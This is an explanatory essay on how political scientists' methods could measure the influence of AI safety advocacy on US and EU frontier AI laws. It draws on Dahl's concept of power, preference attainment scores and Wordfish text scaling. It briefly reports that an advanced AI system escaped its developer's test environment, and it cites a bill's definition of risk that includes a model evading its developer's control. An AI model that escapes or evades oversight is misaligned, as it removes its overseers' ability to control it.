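# Measuring the political influence of AI safety advocacy with the methods of interest group research

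## AI safety advocates and the laws they have tried to shape

An interest group is an organisation that tries to shape public policy without seeking office. Trade unions, charities, professional bodies and trade associations are interest groups, and so is a single company when it presses for or against a law. Lobbying, the most direct method, means contacting legislators, regulators or their staff about a particular decision through meetings, letters, testimony or suggested wording. Groups also commission research, buy advertising, place people in government jobs and spend money on elections. Political scientists have long asked how much these activities affect what governments do, which is hard to determine because a law that a group wanted may have passed for reasons unrelated to the group.

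The AI safety movement consists of the nonprofits, funders, researchers and campaigners who press governments to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It became visible in capitals after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Leicht (2024) recounts in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that policy organisations worried about the most powerful models then saw a chance to gain lasting political influence. The movement focuses mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which recent laws and bills define by the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, or both.

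The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

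Groups that work on privacy, discrimination or jobs often want AI laws, sometimes the same ones as the AI safety movement. For example, the Hollywood union SAG-AFTRA endorsed a California AI safety bill in 2024. A side here means all the actors who seek the same outcome on an issue, so such groups can be on the movement's side without belonging to the movement.

### Who takes part

Much of the movement's money comes from a few philanthropic funders. The best known is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

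Policy nonprofits do legal and technical work, which includes analysing bills, proposing wording and briefing staff. Examples are the Institute for Law & AI and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Campaign groups, such as Encode AI, which began as a youth organisation, focus more on mobilising supporters and pressing legislators in public. The two kinds overlap, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group, does some of both.

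Fellowship programmes train people with technical knowledge and place them in government offices. Of these programmes, critics most often mention the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has placed fellows in Congress and federal agencies.

AI companies are a separate category, even when they agree with the movement, because they have a commercial stake in the rules that bind them and their rivals. They are also hard to classify permanently as allies or opponents, because their positions depend on the bill. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, while OpenAI and Meta had opposed its predecessor, SB 1047, the year before. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, but his company xAI later sued over Colorado's AI Act, a broader law on automated decisions.

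The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association, argues for a single national AI standard. Its chief economist has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The same article reports that CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but Lamont signed it. Large, established lobbies lose too, so a list of the AI safety movement's losses does not prove that the movement is weak.

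### The contested decisions

Eight decisions come up repeatedly in arguments about the movement's effect. Several involve preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws.

| Date | Decision | What happened | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The Act entered into force with duties for providers of general-purpose models and extra duties for the most capable ones | The rules have applied since August 2025; the European Commission may fine providers from August 2026 |
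| 29 September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after the legislature had passed it | Dead; SB 53 followed a year later |
| 1 July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from a budget bill | Never became law |
| 29 September 2025 | California SB 53 | Newsom signed it | In force since January 2026 |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws | President Donald Trump told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state laws | In effect, with no statute behind it |
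| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| By early June 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | The state legislature passed it | Members of Congress treat it as one of three main state frontier laws |
| 23 July 2026 | Federal FRONTIER Act | Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced it | Not enacted; Trahan is rewriting it |

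The California, New York and Illinois measures all deal with frontier developers and severe risk, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names them as the targets of the July bill's preemption clause.

The moratorium and the executive order were both attempts to limit state AI laws. In September 2025, after the Senate vote, the moratorium's sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, said the idea was "not at all dead" (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). The order, issued three months later, set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that governors of both parties objected, including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Newsom.

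The order's effect is hard to determine. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law built around consumer notices, before any court had ruled on the suits from xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports this sequence but does not establish whether the suits caused the change.

### Federal legislation in December 2026

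Congress has passed no law on frontier models. The bill that has come closest to having an effect began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. Its preemption clause would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two software and technology trade associations among the draft's supporters. The consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge and the union federation AFL-CIO criticised the preemption clause. The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

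Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes more duties on larger ones. A large developer, with gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed outside body to judge whether its precautions are good enough. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, states could not impose new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting.

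Most groups in the movement welcomed this version with reservations. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) reflects this general view in its title. AVERI wanted state laws to stay in place until their federal replacements were ready. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, and said that passing it looked like "a pretty heavy lift". His comment appears in *What They’re Saying*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that collects praise and is therefore a poor guide to how many groups objected.

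Progress through the House was slow. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but no part of the package had reached the House floor yet.

The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), they will hold the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version with what she calls floor preemption, under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect the public less than it does. She has not released the full text. Politico has reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has yet to agree to the changes.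 Since bills lapse when a Congress ends, she will need to reintroduce the bill in January unless the outgoing House acts first.

Members of Congress have also made other proposals on AI. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for many bills on AI systems and data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI, as McQue (2026) reports in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. House leaders of both parties in the current Congress also support adding limits on advanced chip exports to China to the year-end defence bill. A scandal over the head of chipmaker Nvidia and a suspected Chinese agent strengthened that push.

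For now, the binding American rules on frontier AI are state rules, and the obstacle to a federal law is President Trump. He prefers what he calls self-policing, and in September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the largest AI companies. With every member voting, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, about 31 and 11 more than a united Democratic party could supply. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that none of the three speakers on a Washington panel on 1 December predicted a comprehensive law within a year. The speakers were a Republican state legislator who favours state AI laws, the head of CCIA and the head of a privacy group.

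### Two claims about the same record

Critics of the movement say that a small network steers AI policy. They say a few rich donors pay for the research, the campaigns and the staff in government offices, and that the resulting regulation suits the leading companies. Leicht, who is sympathetic to the movement's aims, noted in 2024 that opponents had described testing requirements as regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to restrain, because the requirements matched what the leading developers already wanted. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, made a similar charge in October 2025, when he blamed Anthropic for the rush of state AI bills. He was accusing a company, and people who make this charge often don't clearly distinguish the company from the movement.

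Advocates of regulation say nearly the opposite, that the companies outspend them and they mostly lose. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wrote in December 2025 that AI companies had put "hundreds of millions of dollars" that year into political action committees, which raise and spend money on American elections. His group is an ally of the AI safety movement on preemption but not part of it, and he gave the figure in passing, without a breakdown.

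In December 2024, Leicht doubted that two years of advocacy had much improved the chances of comprehensive safety legislation by 2028. In his assessment, SB 1047 had failed and left its opponents energised, President Biden's executive order on AI was in danger, and the EU rules had used up a great deal of goodwill.

That verdict has held up only in part. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all came later, and by July 2026 Leicht himself described the FRONTIER Act as "worth going for". But he had asked about comprehensive legislation, and there is still none at the federal level.

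The two claims are less contradictory than they sound, because a movement can have far more money than most causes of its size and still have far less than the industry it wants to regulate. A list of wins and losses, such as the table above, is not enough to decide between them, because it leaves out the reasons for each decision.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, for example, moved twice between June and November 2026 towards what safety groups and their allies had asked for. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for the first change in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Public Knowledge, which had criticised the draft, came to support the bill after the change, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's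 office. But in the same announcement another co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, pointed to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. The second change followed an election in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Pressure in the same direction thus came from advocates, allied groups, the incident and voters within five months.

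Political scientists have three main methods for measuring influence in a case like this. Preference attainment scores how close the final policy came to what each group wanted. To measure attributed influence, researchers ask participants or experts which groups mattered, usually in a survey or interviews. Process tracing tests rival explanations of a single decision against detailed evidence about how officials reached it.

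## What influence means, and how it differs from success and access

All three methods estimate how much difference a group made to a decision. To define that difference, political scientists usually start from Robert Dahl's 1957 article *The Concept of Power*. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right-hand side of the road. The drivers all do so, but he has no power over them, because they would have driven on the right anyway. A policeman who orders cars to turn at a junction where most go straight ahead does have power, because the cars would not have turned without him. Dahl therefore defines A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He uses "power" and "influence" interchangeably.

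He also expresses the idea in probabilities. Let p₁ be the chance that B does something if A acts, and p₂ the chance that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power is then

M = p₁ − p₂

In one of his examples, the Senate has a 0.4 chance of voting to raise taxes if the President appeals for the increase on national television and a 0.1 chance if he does not, so M is 0.3. If the two chances are equal, M is zero and A has no power in the matter.

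The same subtraction works for an interest group and a policy:

influence = outcome with the group − outcome without the group

The outcome can be the chance that a bill passes, the strictness of a law, or the number of companies it covers. Researchers can observe the outcome with the group's participation or without it, but not both. If the group took part, they have to estimate the counterfactual, which is what the outcome would have been without the group.

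"Without the group" can mean two things. Dahl compares what happens when someone performs a particular act with what happens when they don't. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) uses a broader definition from Jack Nagel, who defines influence as a causal link between what an actor wants and what happens. The two definitions lead to different conclusions when officials anticipate a group's reaction. Dür's example is the EU's farm policy, where the European Commission probably considers how farm lobbies will respond before it proposes any reform. If those lobbies stayed silent about one proposal, it might come out the same, but it would probably look different if they did not exist. The broader comparison is better for assessing a whole movement, and the narrower one for judging whether a particular campaign was worth its cost.

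Dahl adds two conditions that help rule out false claims of influence. The act must come before the response, and there must be a connection between the two parties. A safety group that published a proposal after a senator had finished drafting the same clause could not have influenced the draft unless it had been in touch with the senator earlier.

### Success, access, effort and reputation

Success means getting the outcome one wanted, whatever caused it. It can be a very misleading measure of influence. Dahl gives the example of a study in which he and two colleagues ranked 34 senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of what each senator did before a vote, so they used the votes themselves. A senator who only guessed which side would win and voted with it would have ranked first. Dahl calls this the problem of the chameleon. An advocacy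 group that endorsed only bills already certain to pass would have an equally impressive record.

Access means contact with officials, such as meetings, testimony or staff ties. It gives a group a chance to influence a decision, but officials often meet with groups because they already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, cite evidence that legislators' offices often ask like-minded lobbyists for help. A long list of meetings may therefore show only that officials already agreed with the group. A group with few meetings can still have influence by changing public opinion or affecting who wins elections.

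Effort is also a poor guide to influence. Lowery (2005), in *Why Do Organized Interests Lobby?*, notes that Microsoft did not lobby until the mid-1990s but was spending $6.36 million a year on it by 2000, while the Justice Department was prosecuting it as a monopolist. The company kept lobbying after the new administration dropped the case, which Lowery attributes mainly to wanting insurance against future threats. Effort also tends to be highest where influence is hardest to get, a pattern Lowery calls the paradox of lobbying. He reads the research as showing that lobbying works best when a few organisations press a narrow, technical point that the public ignores, and worst when many organisations fight over a prominent issue.

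Reputation is what other people believe about a group's influence. The belief may be accurate, but groups have reasons to distort it. Dür notes that they may exaggerate their influence to impress their members, or play it down so that opponents do not organise against them.

### Four hard cases

The table below uses invented numbers to show how the definition applies to four difficult cases. Each law has a position on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the law the group wants and 4 is the current law.

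| Case | Outcome with the group | Outcome without it | Influence | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials already agreed | 8 | 8 | 0 | A large win |
| The group averted a worse law | 4 | 1 | +3 | Nothing happened |
| The group provoked its opponents | 2 | 4 | −2 | Strong opponents beat the group |
| The group changed only the wording | 6 | 5 | +1 | The bill would have passed anyway |

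A group may get what it wants because officials already agreed with it. The British political philosopher Brian Barry called the chance of getting what one wants without trying "luck", and the extra chance that comes from trying "decisiveness". He defined success as the sum of the two. If a bill has a 0.80 chance of passing without a group's help and 0.85 with it, the group will usually succeed, but its decisiveness is only 0.05.

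A group's luck at one stage may result from its influence at an earlier one. If Congress passes a frontier AI law in 2027, the safety movement will owe part of its success to voters' concern about AI in the November 2026 election. The movement may have helped create that concern, in which case some of its luck resulted from its own influence. The same is true of a group that helped elect the officials who now agree with it.

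Dür points out that a group can fail to move policy in the direction it wants and still have influence, because it prevented something worse. Influence should therefore be measured against what would have happened without the group, which may be very different from the status quo. When the Senate dropped the moratorium on state AI laws, for example, those laws stayed as they were. If the moratorium would otherwise have passed, its opponents achieved a great deal. The margin of 99 to 1 makes it unlikely that any one group decided the final vote, but senators may have joined the winning side after a closer contest behind the scenes, so the margin does not show whether the safety movement helped defeat the moratorium.

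An interest group can provoke opposition and push an outcome away from what it wants. Dahl calls this negative power, and his measure of power, M, falls below zero when it happens. His example is a father who asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, which inevitably makes the boy go swimming when he would otherwise have stayed in. Lowery cites a 1987 study in which business groups that tried to win over the public through the media got the opposite of what they intended more often than not.

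Leicht thought that the fight over SB 1047 had energised the opponents of AI safety legislation. If those opponents then defeated another bill that would otherwise have passed, the movement's influence on that bill was negative. But AI companies had strong reasons to organise anyway, and California enacted SB 53 a year later, perhaps partly because of the earlier fight. Whether the movement's influence was positive or negative can therefore depend on how many years and bills a researcher counts.

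Counter-mobilisation of this kind differs from a contest in which both sides would have lobbied anyway. Suppose that in such a contest a law would end up at 2 without the safety groups, at 6 without the companies, and at 4 with both. Each side has moved the law by two points, but an observer who sees it stay at 4 may wrongly conclude that neither had any influence.

An advocacy group may change a bill's wording, and so what the law requires, without affecting whether the bill passes. Whether this counts as influence depends on which outcome the researcher chose. In the FRONTIER Act, for example, a small change to the revenue or spending threshold for audits could change which companies need them without changing any votes.

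Dür and Irina Michalowitz disagree about how much influence the Oil Companies International Maritime Forum, an oil industry body, had on EU policy. The forum opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution, and the EU did not create one. The forum also wanted decisions to move to the international level, and they did. Michalowitz, who studied the case, concluded that the forum was not particularly influential because its influence "only touched upon technical questions". Dür objects that a group that brings the outcome into line with its wishes should count as highly influential. He is right if the forum caused those results, since a technical clause may matter more to a group than the rest of the law.

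### Why lobbyists mostly work with their friends

Researchers since the 1960s have found that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. This would be a strange use of time if influence meant changing the minds of undecided legislators, which is how people often picture lobbying.

Hall and Deardorff argue that buying votes does not explain the pattern either. One careful study of farm groups implied that they had won votes on the 1985 farm bill with extra contributions of only about $180. Many public interest groups have no campaign money to offer, yet legislators' offices regularly ask them to testify and to help.

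Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbying is mainly a "legislative subsidy". Legislators care about many issues and have too little staff time for them, while a lobbyist specialises in a few. The lobbyist gives allies policy analysis, draft amendments, speeches and news of how other members intend to vote. This lets the allies do more to advance their goals without changing those goals.

An invented example shows why the strongest allies are the best targets. Suppose an office has 100 staff hours and spends 10 of them on AI. A safety group writes a speech that would have taken the staff five hours, which gives the office the equivalent of 105 hours. If the office still spends a tenth of its time on AI, work on AI rises by only half an hour, and the other four and a half hours go to other issues. In an office that spends half its time on AI, work on AI would rise by two and a half hours.

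Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles a matching grant, in which the donor pays only if the recipient contributes as well. A group that offers to help with an amendment needs the legislator to assign staff to it and use their standing with colleagues. The group's help lets the office achieve more with each hour it spends on AI, which gives the office a reason to move time there, sometimes from an issue it cares about less. The group can therefore change what the office does without changing the legislator's opinions.

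Hall and Deardorff do expect lobbyists to try to persuade legislators when the legislator's preference is weak, a public vote is likely to decide the matter, and the result is in doubt. An attempt to override a presidential veto of a frontier AI law would probably meet all three conditions, because it would need Republican votes. Even then, groups often work through allied legislators, telling them which colleagues are wavering and why. Studies that look for a link between each legislator's vote and the lobbying that legislator received will miss this indirect lobbying and underestimate how much lobbying matters.

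The subsidy model fits much of the legal and technical work that AI policy nonprofits do. It also suggests a plausible way for a small movement to have influence, because groups can use expertise to gain access without campaign money. But Hall and Deardorff warn that better-funded groups can pay for more expertise, so the access that public interest groups get does not offset the advantage of business.

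Hall and Deardorff's 2006 model doesn't prove that such help makes a difference, either; it offers hypotheses for other researchers to test. By the counterfactual definition, a subsidy has influence only if it leads to work that the legislator would not otherwise have done. If a senator's staff would have written the same amendment a week later, or a university professor would have supplied the same analysis, the group saved the staff some work but had little influence on the law.

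### Why the counterfactual is hard to estimate

Researchers rarely know what everyone wanted and did, and some cases are hard to judge even when they do. Dür and De Bièvre (2008), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, point out that a group's public position may not be its real preference. Groups in a negotiation have reason to ask for more than they expect to get, so a large gap between their demands and the final law does not show that they were weak. For example, most safety groups welcomed the FRONTIER Act with reservations, and an outsider cannot easily tell which reservations were essential and which were bargaining positions.

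Other forces also affect the same decision, so a group may look more influential than it is when public opinion supports it, and less influential than it is when opponents and public opinion are against it.

Influence is also hard to measure because groups can exert it in several ways. They can lobby officials directly, help to choose those officials, or campaign to change public opinion. Companies can also influence policy through where they choose to invest, without lobbying. Dür adds that groups can act at different stages, from setting the agenda to putting a law into effect. A researcher who sees an EU law pass with hardly any lobbying may conclude that interest groups had no influence, even if they shaped the text before the Commission proposed it.

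Dür and De Bièvre recommend that researchers ask explicitly what would have happened without the group's lobbying. This requires them to spell out how the decision was made and what each participant would otherwise have done. The finding about that decision becomes more reliable, but harder to apply to other decisions. Dür thinks researchers should still try to measure influence despite the difficulties, because it is not very different from establishing any other kind of cause.

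### Whether researchers define influence too narrowly

In a 2013 article, Lowery complained that the field measures influence too narrowly. A study that compares lobbying with votes covers only bills that reached a vote, so it misses much of what groups may achieve. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz raised a similar problem in 1962, when they argued that power also works by keeping issues off the agenda. Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that power can also keep people from recognising their own interests.

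Dür and De Bièvre accept that these forms of power exist, but observe that each addition made power harder to study without drawing criticism, and that many researchers avoided the subject as a result. They prefer to study control over political outcomes and admit that this leaves something out.

A narrow measure could miss a substantial part of the AI safety movement's influence. A researcher who asks whether safety groups improved the FRONTIER Act takes for granted that Congress is considering a bill about catastrophic risk from AI. The movement had spent years arguing that such risks deserved legislation, and putting them on the agenda may have been its largest effect. That effect is also the hardest to check, because AI systems became much more capable over the same years, and one had escaped from its test environment. To estimate the movement's influence on the agenda, a researcher would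 have to judge whether those events alone would have made members of Congress equally concerned.

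## Preference attainment, or how close policy came to what a group wanted

A preference attainment score measures success, and showing influence requires a further argument. Even so, the approach became so common that Vannoni (2016) wrote in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models* that it had "monopolised" recent research on the subject.

Researchers can apply the preference attainment method to hundreds of groups at once. Dür points out that they may also detect influence even when all the lobbying was secret, because influence should show up in the outcome whichever route it took.

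### From a law to a score

A researcher first splits the law into issues, each a single question on which the participants disagreed, such as how large a developer must be before it needs an audit. The split matters because a group may win the one clause it cares about and lose everything else. But a finer split makes it harder to find out what every group wanted on each question.

The researcher then draws each issue as a line, usually from 0 to 100, and marks on it each group's ideal point (the outcome it would choose), the status quo, the reversion point (the policy that applies if there is no agreement) and the final outcome. The reversion point is nearly always the same as the status quo, but the two differ when the current law is about to expire.

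The simplest score is a yes or no. Dür describes a study of 26 EU issues in which Christine Mahoney coded whether the outcome reflected each group's preferences. A slightly finer scale gives 2 points if a group got all it wanted, 1 if it got part and 0 if it got nothing. Coders can apply this scale quickly, but it gives a score of 1 both to a group that got a tenth of its demands and to one that got nine tenths. It also doesn't measure whether the group would have been better off with no law.

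Spatial scores use the distances on the line. Suppose the status quo is 0 and a new law ends up at 60. Group A wanted 100 and group B wanted 20. Both finish 40 points from their ideal, so a plain distance score rates them equally. But the law moved policy 60 points closer to A's ideal and 20 points farther from B's.

Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall (2014), in *Measuring lobbying success spatially*, compared several ways of taking the reversion point into account. The one that the same three researchers later used as their main measure is

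s = |x − R| − |x − O|

where x is the group's ideal point, R is the reversion point and O is the outcome. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts. In the example:

- Group A: |100 − 0| − |100 − 60| = 100 − 40 = 60
- Group B: |20 − 0| − |20 − 60| = 20 − 40 = −20

So A gained 60 points and B lost 20. If no law passes, the outcome equals the reversion point and every group scores 0, including the one that killed the bill. A group whose preferred policy is the status quo can never score above 0, however well it lobbies. The safety groups that wanted state AI laws left alone could therefore have scored no more than 0 on the moratorium.

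A variant adds 100 to s and divides by |x − O| + 100, so a group scores higher when the outcome is close to its ideal point as well as when it improves on the reversion point. Group A then scores 160/140, or about 1.14, and B scores 80/140, or about 0.57. A third group with an ideal point of 60 would also have gained 60 points, but it would score 1.6 because the outcome matched its ideal point exactly.

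Using simulations and real EU data, Bernhagen and colleagues found that measured success depends on whether the score includes a reversion point. Different ways of including it gave largely similar results, but relative improvement calculated as a fraction correlated at only 0.54 with relative improvement calculated as a difference.

Vannoni raises a different objection, that this kind of measure ignores the status quo. Suppose a law at 50 is about to expire, which would return policy to 0, and Congress replaces it with one at 40. A group whose ideal is 100 has gained 40 points compared with letting the law expire but lost 10 compared with the existing law. Both numbers are correct, and the better one depends on whether renewal was in doubt. Vannoni's example of an EU tobacco directive also shows that the result depends on which policy dimensions the researcher uses. The reference point would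 have been much closer to the tobacco industry's wishes if he had looked only at how much the EU intervened.

### Finding out what groups wanted

The largest EU study of this kind, *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall 2015), used interviews about 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. It was part of INTEREURO, a joint project of researchers in eight European countries and the United States. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall interviewed Commission officials who had worked on each proposal, for 70 minutes on average. An official named up to three issues on which outside groups had disagreed, put the two groups furthest apart at 0 and 100, and then placed the other groups, the EU institutions, the outcome and the reversion point between them. The interviews covered 112 issues and 1,043 group positions, 651 of them from business.

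One issue was car tyre noise. Tyre and car manufacturers opposed any tightening of the limits, so their position was 0, the same as the reversion point. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all passenger car tyres, so their position was 100. The final law set limits between 70 and 74 decibels depending on the tyre's width, and the official placed it three quarters of the way towards the environmental groups' position. By the formula, the environmental groups gained 75 points and the manufacturers lost 75.

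Officials can misremember, and they may have a stake in how events are described. Dür and colleagues therefore compared 251 of the positions with what the same groups had written to the Commission during public consultations. Human coders sorted the documents into three broad positions on each issue, and the results agreed closely with the officials' placements (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

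Other researchers take positions straight from documents. Klüver (2009), in *Interest group influence on EU policy-making*, used groups' written responses to the Commission's online consultations. She compared the Commission's consultation draft with the proposal it later adopted, to see which groups it had moved towards. For the positions she used Wordfish, a program that estimates where texts stand from how often they use each word. The model is

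y_ij ~ Poisson(λ_ij), with λ_ij = exp(α_i + ψ_j + β_j × ω_i)

Here y_ij is the number of times word j appears in text i. The model treats this count as a random draw with expected value λ_ij. α_i allows for the length of the text, and ψ_j for how common the word is. ω_i is the text's position on the scale, and β_j is how strongly the word separates texts at one end of the scale from those at the other.

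A word such as "the" has a large ψ and a β near zero, because everyone uses it. In a set of texts about AI audits, "mandatory" might have a β of 0.7. If α and ψ add up to 1, a text at position +1 should contain the word about 5.5 times and a text at −1 about 1.3 times. The program estimates the positions that best explain the actual counts.

Wordfish requires no prior knowledge of any group's position. Wordscores, an older program, requires reference texts whose positions the researcher already knows, and these rarely exist for interest groups. But Wordfish picks up the main difference in vocabulary, which could separate lawyers from engineers instead of supporters from opponents, so researchers have to prepare the texts carefully. Klüver removed contact details, passages that did not concern the policy, and any questions that groups had copied from the Commission, because the copied words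 would have made those groups look closer to the Commission. She also dropped word stems that appeared in 15% or fewer of the texts on an issue.

Wordfish also sets the average position on each issue to 0 and the spread to 1, so a one-unit gap on tyre noise is not comparable to a one-unit gap on pesticides. Klüver avoided this problem by asking simpler questions, such as whether the Commission moved towards a group and whether the gap between them shrank. Her three versions of the score correlated at 0.82 or more.

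The program works worst on short legal texts, which matter most in many disputes, because short documents give unreliable results and legal drafting often obscures the political disagreement. Like most studies of this type, Klüver's also removed numbers and currencies from the texts before analysis. This would be a serious loss for frontier AI bills, whose reach depends on figures such as the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations.

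Large language models could remove several of these obstacles. A researcher can describe an issue in ordinary words, give the model a group's letter, and ask where the group's position falls on the line or whether it takes a position at all. The model can interpret a revenue threshold, work with a two-page letter, and code many issues from one document, whereas Wordfish gives each text a single position. Splitting laws into many narrow issues would then take much less work.

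However, a model's training data may cover the group or the law, and the model may then attribute a position to the group that the letter does not contain. Researchers can check for this by removing names and dates and seeing whether the answers change. They also need a comparison like INTEREURO's, in which people code a sample independently and the researcher reports how often the model agrees with them. Agreement on long, clear consultation responses would not guarantee agreement on short statements about a bill.

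### What the EU studies found

INTEREURO's main result was that citizen groups did better than business, which surprised people who expected business to dominate Brussels. Dür and colleagues define citizen groups as groups whose cause has no direct link to their members' jobs. On a scale from −100 to 100, these groups gained 25 points on average, while business lost about 2. (In a later check, the researchers give the business average as −7.31, without explaining the difference.) About 65% of citizen groups gained more than five points and 12% lost more than five. For business, the figures were 39% and 44%.

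The median positions show how much measured success depends on the reversion point. The medians were 0 for the reversion point, 27 for business, 50 for the outcome, 70 for the Commission and 100 for citizen groups. Business was 23 points from the outcome and citizen groups were 50 points from it, so a plain distance score would rate business as more successful. But compared with the reversion point, the outcome was 50 points closer to the median citizen group's position and only 4 points closer to the median business position.

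Dür and colleagues attribute the pattern to the Commission's interests, since it expands its role by proposing regulation and avoids proposals that are likely to fail. Of its 125 proposals from 2008, 108 had been completed by the time of the study and only eight had lapsed or been withdrawn. Citizen groups usually wanted more regulation too, so they had a powerful ally. Business did better where it had less opposition. It gained almost 10 points on issues with little conflict among groups and lost almost 9 on issues with a lot. It gained 24 points where the European Parliament was mostly limited to giving its opinion, but lost about 3 where the Parliament had full powers to legislate.

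By contrast, Klüver's preliminary results, from 15 issues, suggest that group type made little difference. The Commission moved towards 52.4% of groups that defend a section of society, such as farmers or chemical companies, and 50.0% of groups that defend a cause, a difference that chance could easily produce. Two other factors mattered much more. Groups with many others on their side were more successful, and the odds of success were between 2.4 and 5.3 times higher for groups that were on the same side of the Commission's first draft as existing EU law. Klüver (2011), in *The contextual nature of lobbying*, again concluded that the circumstances of an issue can help or hamper lobbyists.

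The two studies measure different things, which may account for much of their disagreement. Suppose policy is scored by how strict it is, with 0 meaning no EU law. There is currently no law, and a business group wants to keep it that way. The Commission drafts a proposal at 80, the group persuades it to soften the proposal to 70, and the final law ends up at 50. Klüver would count the group as successful because the Commission moved towards it. Dür and colleagues would give it −50 because it now faces a law it did not want. Whether an interest group "won" depends on the starting point, and the group's critics and supporters will tend to choose different ones.

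The two studies also differ on how the number of groups on a side relates to success. In INTEREURO, groups on larger sides tended to have slightly lower success, though this result was not robust. The INTEREURO researchers later moved from the claim that business usually loses to the weaker claim that it is no more influential than other interests, in *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union* (Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen 2018).

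### Exaggerated demands

A researcher who takes a group's exaggerated demands literally may score the group wrongly. *How To Measure Interest Group Influence*, a paper on Italy's professional bodies, argues that this problem is so serious that influence can be measured only for groups defending the status quo, because it is clear what they want.

The paper applies this idea to a 2006 government decree that opened up the Italian professions, for example by abolishing minimum fees. Twelve academic experts rated how much each clause changed existing policy, from 0.25 for an insignificant change to 1 for a very significant one. The score is the share of the proposed change that disappeared before parliament passed the law:

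influence = (change proposed − change enacted) / change proposed × 100

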